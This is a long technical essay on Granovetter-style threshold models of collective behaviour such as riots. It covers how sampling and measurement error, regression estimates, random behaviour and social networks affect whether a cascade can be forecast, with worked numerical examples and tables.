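Sampling variation shrinks as crowds grow. If 5 per cent of a population have thresholds below some level, the share in a random crowd will typically differ from that by about 2.2 percentage points in a crowd of 100 and 0.2 points in a crowd of 10,000. Once such differences are much smaller than the margin by which a riot stops or spreads in the population as a whole, nearly all crowds from that population will do the same thing. With normally distributed thresholds, a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 12, the riot stops by a margin of 0.34 points. At the threshold level where that margin is measured, the typical difference is about 0.75 points in a crowd of 1,000, so some of those crowds would riot in full. In a crowd of 100,000 it is under 0.08 points, and almost none would.

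If the population is exactly at its tipping point, one crowd's behaviour can't be predicted however large the crowd is. *Exact Scaling Theory of Social Tipping Phenomena in Finite Populations* (2026) considers populations whose threshold curve just touches the diagonal somewhere in the middle. Because of random variation, a single crowd's own curve may be slightly above or below the diagonal there. The gap shrinks as crowds grow, but whether the curve is above or below still decides the outcome. Some crowds therefore end with low participation and others with high participation, even when N is very large. Granovetter's normal distribution of thresholds with a standard deviation of 12.22 is of this kind. Some crowds of a million drawn from it would stop at around 6 per cent participation and others would reach nearly 100 per cent.

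The range of conditions around the tipping point in which the outcome is in doubt does shrink, at a rate that depends on the distribution of thresholds. Fontanari's two papers compare two families of distributions in which a single instigator starts the cascade.

In the family F(x) = x^α, the tipping point is at α = 1. Near it, the gap between the curve and the diagonal is at most about 0.37 × |α − 1|, while sampling variation moves a crowd's own curve by an amount proportional to 1/√N. When these two quantities are of similar size, chance can put a crowd's curve on the wrong side of the diagonal. The range of α where this can happen therefore narrows in proportion to 1/√N, so a crowd 100 times as large has a range one tenth as wide.

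*Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model* obtains the same rate from the probabilities of large cascades, but restricts it to cascades that involve a substantial share of the population. Whether a cascade starts depends on how many people are willing to follow a lone instigator. The average number is about N × F(1/N), which for this family is N^(1−α). In a population of a million with α = 0.95, that average is only about two, so 14 per cent of the time there happens to be nobody willing to follow and the instigator riots alone. This happens even though the curve predicts that everyone will riot and α is well outside the range where chance variation across the whole population could matter.

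This early stage explains the much slower narrowing in the other family, the beta distributions with β below 1, where many people have thresholds close to 100 per cent. At α = 1 the curve lies far below the diagonal at middling levels of participation, so a big riot is practically impossible in a large population. Each rioter directly brings in β more people on average, so with β = 0.5 the expected total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or two rioters, however large the population.

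If α is slightly below 1, each early rioter brings in about β × N^(1−α) others on average. A cascade has a real chance of growing large only if this number exceeds one. With β = 0.5, α must be below about 0.90 for a population of a thousand and below about 0.95 for a million. The gap between this limit and 1 is ln 2/ln N, so it only halves when the population grows from a thousand to a million. In the family F(x) = x^α, the same increase would narrow the range for large cascades about thirtyfold.

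Fontanari had already found both rates in the June paper, partly by simulation, but the derivation wrongly assumed that the order of recruitment stops mattering in a large population, so that Q(k) is roughly F(k/N)^k. A published comment by R. Zeraoulia showed that this approximation can fail, and the November paper replaces it. The approximation fails when low thresholds are scarcer than high ones. For F(x) = x² and a crowd of 100, it overstates by a factor of more than a million the chance that 49 given people can follow an instigator in sequence. Both rates still hold after the correction. The average of two rioters at β = 0.5 comes from Zeraoulia's work and replaces Fontanari's simulation estimate of 1.20.

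The slow rate means that even a large population can fall far short of the predicted number of rioters. In a population of a million with α = 0.9 and β = 0.5, the threshold curve meets the diagonal at about 0.15 per cent, which predicts about 1,500 rioters. Applying the ordered-threshold condition to the first few recruits shows that in roughly a quarter of such populations the cascade stops long before that, usually with fewer than ten people. Both outcomes involve a tiny share of the population, but an observer would see a large difference between them.

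## How many thresholds must be measured, and how accurately?

An error in F(x) doesn't change a forecast if it is smaller than the forecast's margin. To keep the error that small, a forecaster has to know how many people to survey and how precisely to measure each person's threshold. A bigger survey reduces the error from leaving people out, but it doesn't reduce errors in the individual measurements, which can reverse a forecast on their own. The calculations below use Granovetter's normal example, with a mean threshold of 25 per cent, and a crowd so large that chance differences between crowds don't matter.

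### How many people to survey

Suppose the forecaster draws n people at random and learns each one's threshold without error. The share of the sample with a threshold of at most x is then the natural estimate of F(x). In 1956 Aryeh Dvoretzky, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved a limit on how far such an estimate is likely to stray from the true curve, but they left one constant unspecified. Pascal Massart found the best possible constant in 1990. With it, the probability that the two curves differ by more than e anywhere is at most 2exp(−2ne²). *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) presents the result as a band around the estimated curve that contains the true curve with a chosen confidence. For confidence 1 − a, the band has a half-width of at most e if

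n ≥ ln(2/a) / (2e²).

The inequality holds for every threshold distribution, so the forecaster doesn't have to assume anything about the distribution's shape. Halving the error requires measuring four times as many people, because the error is squared in the inequality.

At 95 per cent confidence, a is 0.05 and n is about 1.84/e². With a standard deviation of 11, the margin is 1.92 points, so the forecaster needs 1.84/0.0192², or about 5,000 thresholds. With a standard deviation of 12, the margin falls to 0.34 points and the forecaster needs about 160,000.

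| Standard deviation of thresholds | Margin (percentage points) | Sample needed for the whole curve | Sample needed for one level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 | 1,500 | 140 |
| 11 | 1.9 | 5,000 | 530 |
| 12 | 0.34 | 160,000 | 19,000 |
| 12.2 | 0.03 | 16 million | 1.9 million |

A sample of this size makes the forecast likely to be right, but the forecaster may not be able to tell that it is. With 5,000 thresholds and a true margin of 1.92 points, the measured margin could by chance come out close to zero, which would not rule out a full riot. The forecaster can rule one out only if the measured margin exceeds the possible error. To be sure of that, the possible error must be at most half the true margin, which takes about 20,000 thresholds at a standard deviation of 11 and more than 600,000 at 12.

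The numbers in the last column of the table are much smaller because, to predict a small cascade, the forecaster only has to confirm that the curve lies below the diagonal at one level. At a standard deviation of 11, the gap is widest at 7.34 per cent, where F is 5.42 per cent. The forecaster therefore has to estimate F at that level to within 1.92 points, which takes about 530 people according to the usual formula for the standard error of a proportion, √(p(1 − p)/n). The sample can be this small partly because the forecaster ignores the rest of the curve, and partly because a share near 5 per cent varies less from sample to sample than a share near 50 per cent, which would take about 2,600 people to estimate equally well.

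The forecaster has to know which level to look at. A small pilot survey can suggest one, and a fresh sample can then test it. This shortcut doesn't work for predicting a large cascade, because a gap at any level can stop it. At a standard deviation of 13, where nearly everyone riots and the margin is 1.2 points, the inequality requires a sample of about 13,000 thresholds.

Forecasters who assume that thresholds follow a normal distribution can measure still fewer people, because they only need to estimate the mean and standard deviation. About 290 people are enough if the standard deviation is 11, and about 10,000 if it is 12. But the lowest few per cent of thresholds determine the outcome, and few respondents have thresholds that low, so this part of the forecast relies on the assumption instead of data. If the true distribution has a slightly thicker tail, a larger sample won't correct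 the forecast.

### Unbiased errors do not cancel

Now suppose each measured threshold is too high or too low by an independent amount that averages zero. The overestimates and underestimates cancel in the average threshold, which stays at 25, but the measured thresholds are more spread out than the true ones because the variance of the errors adds to the variance of the true thresholds.

If the true thresholds have a standard deviation of 11 and the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 5.4, the measured thresholds have a standard deviation of √(11² + 5.4²), or 12.25. This is above the tipping point of 12.22, so the forecaster predicts that nearly everyone will riot, when only about two people in every hundred will. The forecast changes when the standard deviation of the errors reaches 5.33. At 5.3, the measured standard deviation would be 12.21, and the forecaster would predict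 about six rioters in every hundred people.

The errors change the prediction at the low end of the distribution, where each threshold is more common than the one below it. More people have a threshold of 15 than a threshold of 5, so more people are mismeasured from 15 to 5 than from 5 to 15. The measured share of instigators rises from 1.2 to 2.1 per cent, and the measured share of people with thresholds of 7.34 or less rises from 5.42 to 7.48 per cent, which removes the gap that would have stopped the riot.

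A larger sample makes this worse, in a sense. With a few hundred respondents, the forecast might still be right by chance, but with a million, the estimated curve is very precise and wrong, and its confidence band excludes the true curve.

For small independent errors with standard deviation s, the estimated curve is too high by roughly (s²/2)f′(x), where f′(x) is the slope of the threshold density. Halving the errors therefore removes three quarters of this excess. If every respondent instead understates their threshold by two points, the margin of a small cascade shrinks by the same two points. When the thresholds have a standard deviation of 11, a shared bias of 1.9 points is as harmful as independent errors of 5.3 points.

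A forecast can tolerate less independent error when the crowd is closer to its tipping point. The limit is 7.0 points when the true standard deviation of thresholds is 10, but 2.3 points at 12 and only 0.7 at 12.2. Averaging several measurements of each person reduces the error, since k independent measurements divide its standard deviation by √k. Starting from an error of 5.4 points, two measurements per person would be enough at a standard deviation of 11, six at 12 and 55 at 12.2. This works only if the errors are independent, but people remember their earlier answers, and anyone who misjudges their own courage will probably misjudge it the same way next time.

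### Thresholds predicted by regression

Researchers often cannot measure everyone's threshold in advance, so *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* suggests estimating thresholds from villages where an innovation has already spread. The researcher takes each person's place in the order of adoption as their threshold, then uses regression to relate these thresholds to characteristics such as age, education and social position. The resulting equation is used to estimate thresholds in villages that the innovation has not yet reached. Granovetter warned that these estimates would contain errors, because a person's place in the order is an imperfect measure of their threshold and the regression will leave some of the variation in thresholds unexplained.

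Predicting thresholds with a regression understates how much they vary, whereas noisy measurement overstates it. The regression assigns each person the average threshold of people with the same characteristics, which leaves out the variation among those people. If the regression explains a share R² of the variance in thresholds, the standard deviation of the predicted thresholds is √R² times the true one.

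In a crowd whose thresholds have a true standard deviation of 13, nearly everyone riots. A regression that explains 80 per cent of the variance would be exceptionally good in social research, but its predicted thresholds have a standard deviation of 13 × √0.8, or 11.6, and the model then predicts about three rioters in every hundred. The regression misses the unusually bold people because their age and education resemble those of their more cautious neighbours. It would have to explain more than 88 per cent of the variance to forecast this crowd correctly. The requirement is much weaker for crowds further from the tipping point, which may be why David Dozier's forecasts for Korean villages became accurate once his equations explained about half of the variance.

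The forecaster can avoid most of the bunching by predicting a range of thresholds for each person instead of a single number. In this example the unexplained part has a standard deviation of 5.8 points. If the forecaster spreads each person's predicted threshold over a normal distribution with that standard deviation and adds up the results, the forecast recovers the true standard deviation of 13 and correctly predicts a full riot.

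If the original thresholds were measured with error, the regression's residuals contain both real differences between people and measurement errors. Adding all of that variation back reproduces the inflated spread of the noisy data, so a crowd whose thresholds have a true standard deviation of 11, measured with errors whose standard deviation is 5.4, would again seem certain to riot. The forecaster should add back only the real differences, but the regression alone can't separate them from the errors.

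### Correcting for known errors

If the forecaster knows the variance of the measurement errors, the simplest remedy is to subtract it from the variance of the measured thresholds. If the measured thresholds have a standard deviation of 12.25 and the errors have one of 5.4, the true standard deviation is √(12.25² − 5.4²), or 11. Moving every measured threshold about 10 per cent closer to the average then gives the right spread and the right forecast.

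The best estimate of each person's threshold can still give the wrong distribution when the estimates are put together. Only about 81 per cent of the variance in these measurements reflects real differences, so to get the best individual estimates a statistician would move the measured thresholds 19 per cent closer to the average, rather than 10 per cent. The resulting estimates have a standard deviation of only 9.9, so they are too bunched, like the regression predictions.

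The forecaster can estimate the error variance by measuring some people twice, because the difference between two independent measurements of the same person has twice the variance of a single error. This estimate must be accurate near the tipping point. If the true thresholds have a standard deviation of 12 and the errors have a standard deviation of 5.4, the measured thresholds will have a standard deviation of 13.2. A forecaster who puts the standard deviation of the errors at 4.8 will correct 13.2 to 12.25 and predict a full riot, although only about 4 per cent of the crowd will take part. Measuring around 230 people twice would usually be enough to avoid a mistake of that size.

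The correction also assumes that the errors are independent of the true thresholds and that both are normally distributed. Errors at the bottom of the scale often violate these assumptions. If just over 2 per cent of respondents report a threshold of zero out of carelessness or bravado, the estimated curve rises by as much as the entire margin for a standard deviation of 11. These false instigators hardly change the overall spread, so subtracting a variance doesn't remove them.

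The forecaster should remove only the errors that the measurement itself introduces, and keep people's own errors in judging how many others have joined, because those affect how the crowd behaves. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* also considers such misjudgments. Someone with a threshold of 25 who always sees 20 rioters as 25 will act when there are 20, so the forecast should treat 20 as that person's threshold. Granovetter gives the related case of someone with a threshold of 17 per cent who can't distinguish values between 15 and 20, and who therefore acts at 15.

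### Bounding a cascade without predicting it

Sometimes a forecaster only needs to know that a cascade will not exceed a certain size. A lower bound on each person's threshold is enough for this, and accurate estimates are unnecessary.

We can see why by running the model twice, once with the true thresholds and once with these lower bounds, starting both runs with nobody acting. Suppose that at some step everyone acting in the true run is also acting in the lower-bound run. A person joins the true run at the next step because the number acting has reached their threshold. At least as many people are acting in the lower-bound run, and the person's threshold there is no higher, so they will be acting there too. The same holds at every later step. The lower-bound run therefore ends with at least as many people acting, so its size is an upper limit on the real cascade. By the same argument,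 upper bounds on the thresholds give a lower limit.

Suppose the forecaster knows every threshold to within one point in the crowd with a standard deviation of 11. Running the model with all thresholds at their highest and then their lowest possible values predicts that between 1.2 and 2.6 per cent of the crowd will riot. If the forecaster knows the thresholds only to within two points, the range runs from 0.9 per cent to everyone, because two points is more than the margin. The range always contains the true outcome, but it is useful only if the lower bounds on the thresholds are close enough to their true values.

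Threshold estimates need to be accurate only for some people. If at most L members of a crowd have thresholds of L or less, the cascade cannot exceed L people. In a crowd of 1,000 with a standard deviation of 11, about 54 people have thresholds of 73 or less. A forecaster can rule out a riot of more than 73 people by establishing that at least 927 members have thresholds above 73, whether those thresholds are 200 or 600. The forecaster can even leave 19 people unmeasured and count them all as instigators, since 54 + 19 is 73.

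In practice the lower bounds will sometimes be wrong, and which ones are wrong matters more than how many. If a test wrongly clears one in 20 people with low thresholds, it will miss about three of the 54, well within the 19 such errors that the bound can tolerate. But if the forecaster knows only that one in 20 results is wrong across the whole crowd, up to 50 people might be wrongly cleared, which is too many. Preference falsification of the kind Kuran describes makes the second case a real worry, because it would concentrate the errors among the people with the lowest thresholds.

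The argument also fails if some people's participation discourages others. Irfan and Ortiz (2018), in *On Influence, Stable Behavior, and the Most Influential Individuals in Networks*, point out that following a cascade step by step implicitly assumes that nobody influences anyone else negatively. They allow negative influences and look directly for outcomes in which nobody wants to change their choice. Suppose Ben will act only if Anna doesn't, and ten others will act if Ben does. If Anna in fact never acts, Ben and the ten others will, but a forecaster who cautiously assumes that she has a threshold of zero will predict that she acts alone.

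### Errors in models of influence

Computer scientists have studied a related problem in network models, where the uncertain quantities are usually the strengths of the connections between people. *Stability of Influence Maximization* (He and Kempe, 2015) examines how errors in these strengths affect the choice of a few people to start a cascade, for instance by giving them a new product. It mostly uses the independent cascade model, which has no thresholds. Each newly active person gets one chance to activate each neighbour, and succeeds with a given probability.

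In He and Kempe's clearest example, 200 people are all connected to each other, and each active person has an estimated 1/200 chance of activating each of the others. Each active person then activates about one other on average, so the group is at its tipping point. A single starter reaches 6 people on average if the true probabilities are all 10 per cent lower than estimated, and 15 if they are all 10 per cent higher. The range widens to 4 to 24 with errors of 20 per cent, and to 2 to 67 with errors of 50 per cent. In tests on synthetic networks and two real ones, of co-authors and Twitter users, errors above 20 per cent could distort the results badly. Smaller errors seemed to do less harm, but the tests don't guarantee that they are safe, because He and Kempe's method can underestimate the worst case.

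He and Kempe also prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can even approximately find the group of starters for which the errors matter most. Their 2015 paper corrects their 2014 conference paper, which wrongly claimed a property that would have made the problem manageable. The hard part is searching through all possible groups of starters. Once the starters are fixed, setting all the probabilities as low as possible, or all as high as possible, gives the extreme outcomes, by the same reasoning as for thresholds. In Granovetter's crowd the instigators are the starters, so a forecaster doesn't have to search.

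Independent errors are much less harmful in the independent cascade model than in a threshold model. If each true probability differs from its estimate by a random amount that averages zero, the process behaves exactly as if the estimates were right, because only the average chance of activation matters. A threshold is an all-or-nothing rule, so even errors that average zero change how many people have thresholds low enough to act. He and Kempe nevertheless study worst-case errors because they expect real ones to be systematic. For example, one group might consistently under-report how often they seek advice.

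Errors about who is connected to whom follow a similar pattern. Adiga, Kuhlman and colleagues (2014), in *Sensitivity of Diffusion Dynamics to Network Uncertainty*, added random links to 20 real networks. In the independent cascade model, the final number of people reached changed little unless the transmission probability was close to its critical value. In a network of about 18,000 astrophysics co-authors, that critical value was about 0.04. At a probability of 0.03, an average of eight extra links per person was enough to cause a large cascade, while at 0.02 it took more than twenty.

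For the linear threshold model, in which a person acts once a large enough share of their neighbours has acted, Adiga and colleagues proved that the expected size of a cascade has an upper limit that grows only in proportion to the number of added links. This offers limited reassurance about threshold forecasts because the expected size is an average over many random draws, with everyone's threshold drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The outcome for one particular set of thresholds can still be far from that average, as it was for Granovetter's random crowds.

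Chandrasekhar, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2024), in *Non-robustness of diffusion estimates on networks with measurement error*, are more pessimistic about processes that spread by single contacts, such as diseases and news. They show that missing a tiny fraction of links can lead to a severe underestimate of the spread, because one missed link can carry the process into an unexpected part of the network, where it keeps spreading. In the paper's simulations, forecasts were too low by 22 to 83 per cent. Forecasts can be wrong even when the average number of people each case infects at the start is estimated accurately.

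Extra surveys are unlikely to solve the problem. In one example with a population of a million, Chandrasekhar and colleagues calculate that even a perfect survey of nearly 68,000 people would not give a reliable estimate of how many links are missing. Their results concern the middle of the process, before it has reached everyone it can. Adiga and colleagues also found that the time course was more sensitive than the final size, so the two sets of results conflict less than they seem to.

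### Learning thresholds from observed behaviour

A researcher can also infer thresholds by watching what people do. Someone who holds back while 12 others are acting has a threshold above 12, and someone who joins on seeing 20 has a threshold of at most 20. Each observation narrows the range of possible thresholds for that person, and the researcher can use the lower end of the range directly in the bound on cascade size.

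Theorists usually study this problem in terms of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A learner sees examples, each showing who was acting at one step and who was acting at the next. The learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its model mispredicts at most a share ε of new examples from the same source. *Efficient PAC Learnability of Dynamical Systems Over Multilayer Networks* (2024) calculates how many examples are enough for networks in which people may have several kinds of connection. With one kind of connection and σ unknown thresholds, (σ/ε)ln(σ/δ) examples are enough. For 100 unknown thresholds, an error of 5 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, that is about 15,000 examples.

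Computation can be a bigger obstacle than data. In *PAC Learnability of Node Functions in Networked Dynamical Systems*, Adiga, Kuhlman and colleagues (2019) assume that the network is known. They show that no efficient method can learn thresholds in general from data with both positive and negative examples, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. Learning is efficient if there are few negative examples. *Learning the Topology and Behavior of Discrete Dynamical Systems* (2024) finds that learning the network as well as the thresholds is intractable in general but efficient for several special classes of networks.

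The rule people follow also matters. Chistikov, Estrada and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of PAC Learning of Networks from Opinion Dynamics*, take the rule as known and try to learn who influences whom. The number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the number of possible influencers. An efficient algorithm can find a network that fits the data if a fixed number of agreeing influencers is enough to stop a person from changing their mind and nobody has more than a few influencers. If people instead follow the majority of their influencers, no efficient algorithm can do so in every case, assuming the same conjecture holds. The hard cases may be rare. A heuristic that Chistikov and colleagues designed for majority rule found a network consistent with the data in over 98 per cent of their simulations.

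Narasimhan, Parkes and Singer show that, in the linear threshold model, records of who ended up active can be enough to learn how far a given group of starters will spread a behaviour, even without the order in which people joined. As in the robustness theorem for that model, the learned spread is an average over random thresholds, and the thresholds of particular people remain unknown.

The PAC guarantees all apply to new examples from the same source as the old ones, which limits their value for predicting rare events. Suppose an observer watches a square every evening for a year, and people riot on only one of those evenings. A model in which nobody ever riots is right on 364 evenings out of 365, an error rate well below 1 per cent. The quiet evenings show that the people present were not instigators, but do not show who would join in if someone else broke a window.

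## Do random behaviour and social networks make prediction harder?

The calculations so far assume that people act as soon as participation reaches their threshold and never before, and that everyone sees the whole crowd. Real people hesitate, act on impulse and mostly watch those around them. In simulations, a little randomness often makes a crowd easier to predict, and the effect of a social network on prediction depends on how close the crowd is to its tipping point.

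### Thresholds with a random element

Macy and Evtushenko replaced fixed thresholds with stochastic ones, near which a person acts with some probability and not with certainty. If a person's threshold is T per cent, and L per cent of the group acted at the previous step, the probability that the person acts now is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L))).

The slope m determines how sharply this probability rises as L passes T. A very large m reproduces Granovetter's rule. Most of the simulations use m = 0.2, which has the following effect on someone with a threshold of 25 per cent.

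| Share of the group acting (%) | Chance of acting, fixed threshold | Chance of acting, m = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.7% |
| 15 | 0% | 12% |
| 20 | 0% | 27% |
| 25 | 100% | 50% |
| 30 | 100% | 73% |
| 50 | 100% | 99.3% |

Across all levels of participation, people depart from the fixed rule about 3 per cent of the time. They also decide again at every step, so someone who has joined can stop. Macy and Evtushenko allowed this because if nobody could stop, even a tiny chance of joining would eventually bring everyone in, and the outcome would be trivial.

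They then drew 100 groups of 100 people from Granovetter's normal distribution, with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2, almost exactly at the tipping point. With fixed thresholds, a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the rest stalled. Average participation was 25 per cent, with a standard deviation of 42 points between groups. With m = 0.2, the differences between groups grew slightly at first, but within about 25 steps participation reached 100 per cent and the differences almost vanished.

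A cascade with fixed thresholds stops for good at the first gap, but if thresholds are stochastic, someone just beyond the gap may act anyway. In the riot example, replacing the person with a threshold of 1 left one instigator and two people with a threshold of 2. Once the instigator has broken the window, each of those two has a 45 per cent chance of joining at the next step, so the chance that at least one joins is 70 per cent. If neither does, they may still join later.

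The logistic rule is both gradual and random, so either property could have let cascades cross the gaps. To find out which, Macy and Evtushenko restored the sharp threshold but gave everyone a constant 3 per cent chance of doing the opposite of what it required. Cascades still crossed the gaps, so the randomness was responsible.

### Why noise helps some crowds and not others

In a large group, individual errors average out, so the share acting at the next step is the average of everyone's response functions at the current level. This average curve replaces F(x) on the 45-degree diagram. With the logistic rule, averaging has the same effect as adding to each threshold a random amount with a standard deviation of π/(m√3), or about 9 points when m = 0.2. The crowd therefore behaves like one whose thresholds have a standard deviation of √(12.2² + 9.1²), or 15.2.

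That is well past the tipping point of 12.22, so the model predicts a full riot. The new curve is about four points above the diagonal where the original almost touched it. In a very large crowd, about 5 per cent would act at the first step and nearly everyone would be acting after seven steps. Macy and Evtushenko's groups of 1,000 took about 10 steps.

The four-point margin also explains why small groups remain unpredictable. Where the curve comes closest to the diagonal, sampling variation typically shifts the curve by less than three points in a group of 100 but by almost nine in a group of 10. After 100 steps, the simulated groups of 10 still differed by 21 points, compared with 27 when thresholds were fixed.

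Noise improves prediction much less when thresholds are evenly spread. Smoothing a curve that lies along the diagonal leaves most of it there, so nothing pushes participation strongly up or down. In the simulations of ladders with one gap, noise made outcomes cluster around half participation instead of spreading evenly from 0 to 99, but the average became only a modestly better forecast.

For normally distributed thresholds, noise shifts the tipping point but does not remove it. With a standard deviation of 12.2 and m = 0.2, the tipping point lies at a mean of about 29 instead of 25. A large crowd with a mean of 27 would stay mostly quiet if its thresholds were fixed, but would riot in full with this much noise. A forecaster who believed that m was 0.4 would still predict a small riot. Forecasters therefore have to measure the amount of randomness as well as the thresholds.

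Macy and Evtushenko found a second unpredictable region among groups that would always fail with fixed thresholds because they have too few instigators. In these groups, enough people sometimes act by chance to start the others off, which Macy and Evtushenko call spontaneous instigation. Suppose all 100 members of a crowd have a threshold of 15. With fixed thresholds, nobody acts. With m = 0.2, each person has a 5 per cent chance of acting unprompted, so about five do. Expected participation then rises to 12 per cent, then to 35 per cent, and then to nearly everyone.

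In crowds with somewhat higher thresholds, such a start only sometimes succeeds. Most of the unpredictability there still came from differences in who was in the group. When Macy and Evtushenko gave every group the same typical set of thresholds, fewer cases remained unpredictable.

### How long people wait, and whether they can stop

The main result needed only 25 steps, but time matters more with less noise or higher thresholds. In a supplement, Macy and Evtushenko varied m from 0.125 to 1 and ran the model for up to 500 steps. As chance actions accumulated, cascades succeeded for a wider range of thresholds. The band of unpredictable cases at the edge of that range shifted to different crowds but did not shrink.

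Cascades eventually succeeded whatever the mean and standard deviation, but this can take a very long time. If all 100 people have a threshold of 25 and m is 0.2, fewer than one person acts at a typical step, and the cascade takes off only if about 17 happen to be acting at once.

The model does not fix the length of a step. Twenty-five steps may take a minute if people reconsider every few seconds, or most of a month if they reconsider once a day. The model also assumes that each decision is a fresh draw. But someone who feels unusually bold may stay bold all evening, which amounts to having a different fixed threshold. In a crowd of such people, a cascade that stops at a gap in the thresholds will not restart by chance.

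Allowing people to stop rioting makes little difference in the normal example. When everyone is rioting, even a person with a threshold of 60 has only a 0.03 per cent chance of stopping at the next step. Macy and Evtushenko found no normal distribution in which noise made an otherwise successful cascade fail.

In the crowd with thresholds 0 to 99, by contrast, a riot of 100 wouldn't last. When everyone is rioting, the most reluctant member has a 45 per cent chance of stopping, and about three people would drop out at the next step. Granovetter described a similar process, a "reverse bandwagon", in which some rioters move elsewhere and their departure leads others to stop.

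Some actions, such as signing a petition, are hard to undo, so random behaviour can add participants but not remove them. With m = 0.2, a person with a threshold of 25 has about a 50% chance of acting within 100 steps, even if nobody else does. A forecaster can then be fairly sure that participation will grow large, but not of when it will do so.

In cases between these, the balance of starting and stopping matters. *Persistent Threshold Dynamics with Recovery in Complex Networks* (2019) models agents that become active and recover at random. If recovery is five times as fast as random activation, a sixth of the agents will be active at any time even without social influence. If the two rates are equal, half will be.

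### Friends in the crowd

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* also considers people who pay more attention to their friends. Suppose someone with a threshold of 50 per cent is in a crowd of 100, of whom 48 are rioting. This person has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of them rioting, and gives friends twice the weight of strangers. The apparent share of rioters is then 63 out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and the person joins.

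Granovetter's co-worker Douglas Danforth simulated both crowds in the riot example with many random patterns of friendship. In the crowd with thresholds 0 to 99, almost any pattern kept the riot from reaching 100 people. For most of the combinations he tried, the most common outcome was a single rioter.

Suppose everyone has 25 friends and gives them double weight. If the instigator is a stranger to the person with a threshold of 1 per cent, that person sees one rioter out of a weighted total of 125, or 0.8 per cent, and doesn't join. If they are friends, the share is 1.6 per cent and the person joins. Only about one pair in four are friends, so the riot usually ends with the instigator.

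The other crowd, which has nobody with a threshold of 1, was much less affected. Others sometimes joined its single rioter, especially when friends had strong influence, but the total rarely exceeded five or ten. To bring in someone with a threshold of 2 per cent and 25 friends, the instigator must be one of those friends and have at least as much influence as three strangers. Even then, the remaining thresholds leave so little margin that another missing friendship soon stops the riot.

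The effect was largest when people knew roughly a quarter of the crowd, which Granovetter found hard to explain. One likely reason is that having more friends makes a person more likely to know the instigator, but also makes each friend a smaller part of what that person sees.

Granovetter concluded that friendships may matter very little when an equilibrium is very stable, but can outweigh individual preferences when it is unstable. Networks therefore cause small shifts, as measurement error and random crowds do, and the margin again determines whether those shifts matter. Networks also make the calculation harder. Ishikawa and Fontanari point out that once some ties are stronger than others, the next step depends on which people are acting as well as how many, so the recursion r(t+1) = F(r(t)) is generally no longer exact.

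### When one person can start a cascade on a network

In Danforth's simulations, everyone could still see the whole crowd. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, by the sociologist Duncan Watts (2002), models people who see only a few contacts. A person acts when the share of their contacts who are acting reaches their threshold. If only one of a person's k contacts is acting, that person will join only if their threshold is at most 1/k. Watts calls such people vulnerable, and a single starter can set off a very large cascade only if enough of them are connected to one another.

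Let p_k be the share of people with k contacts, and z the average number of contacts. Following a randomly chosen tie leads to a person with k contacts with probability kp_k/z, because well-connected people are at the end of more ties. That person is vulnerable with probability F(1/k), and has k − 1 other contacts to influence. Each tie that carries the behaviour therefore leads on average to

κ = (1/z) × Σ k(k − 1) p_k F(1/k)

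further ties. A very large cascade is possible in a large random network if κ is greater than 1. If κ is below 1, a single starter's influence soon dies out.

In Watts's main example, everyone has a threshold of 18 per cent. People with five contacts or fewer are vulnerable, while those with six or more need at least two active contacts. κ is about 1.9 when people have three contacts on average, and it falls to 1 at about 5.8 contacts and 0.34 at eight. Below an average of about one contact, the network is too fragmented for anything to spread far. Even a forecaster who knows every threshold exactly can't say whether a large cascade is possible without knowing how many contacts people have.

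Even then, the outcome depends on where the starter is in the network. The chance of a large cascade is roughly the share of people who belong to the largest connected group of vulnerable people or have a contact in it. Once the behaviour has spread through that group, people with more contacts see several others acting, and the cascade usually spreads through almost the whole connected network.

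Near the upper limit on contacts, large cascades are very rare but enormous. In one set of 1,000 simulations, Watts observed a single large cascade, which covered the entire network. An observer who had seen hundreds of tiny cascades there could not have distinguished the network from a stable one.

The limit is less sharp in finite networks. *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) found that cascades occasionally took over networks of 10,000 people where Watts's condition predicts none. The behaviour can jump from one vulnerable group to another, which has the same effect as starting with more people.

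Random behaviour also changes how much particular ties matter. Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018), in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, show that ties between distant parts of a network can speed up the spread when people don't follow their thresholds exactly. A forecaster who maps only local friendships may underestimate how fast a cascade will spread.

### The same thresholds in different places

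Suppose 12 people sit in a circle and each sees only their two neighbours. Six will act if one neighbour acts, and the other six need both neighbours to act. If the two kinds alternate, one starter can bring in at most two others. If the six who need only one neighbour sit next to one another, a starter among them brings in the other five. The two circles have the same thresholds and the same pattern of contacts, and differ only in who sits where.

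People with low thresholds have more effect if they have many contacts. Suppose half the people in a large random network have ten contacts and half have two. Half the people have a threshold of 10 per cent, and the rest have a threshold of 60 per cent.

| Who has the low thresholds | κ |
|---|---|
| The people with ten contacts | 7.5 |
| A random half of the population | 3.8 |
| The people with two contacts | 0.17 |

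A survey of thresholds would give the same F(x) in all three cases, but in the last case a single starter has no chance of causing a large cascade.

Watts found that large cascades tended to be possible in more networks when thresholds varied more, because some people with low thresholds are also well connected. But greater variation in the number of contacts tended to make large cascades possible in fewer networks, because people who are easily influenced only because they have few contacts can't pass the behaviour on to many others.

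*Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades* (Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal, 2026) examines how the two kinds of variation interact as people gain contacts. Extra contacts give each person more people to influence, but also make each person harder for any one contact to persuade. Which effect is stronger depends on how many people have very low thresholds.

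If F(x) is proportional to x^α near zero, κ becomes proportional to z^(1−α) as z grows. When α is below 1, very low thresholds are common, and extra contacts help a cascade spread. When α is above 1, very low thresholds are scarce, and a single starter always fails to set off a cascade if the network is dense enough. When α = 1, κ approaches the density of thresholds at zero. That density is 1 for evenly spread thresholds, so Granovetter's ladder is a borderline case on dense random networks too.

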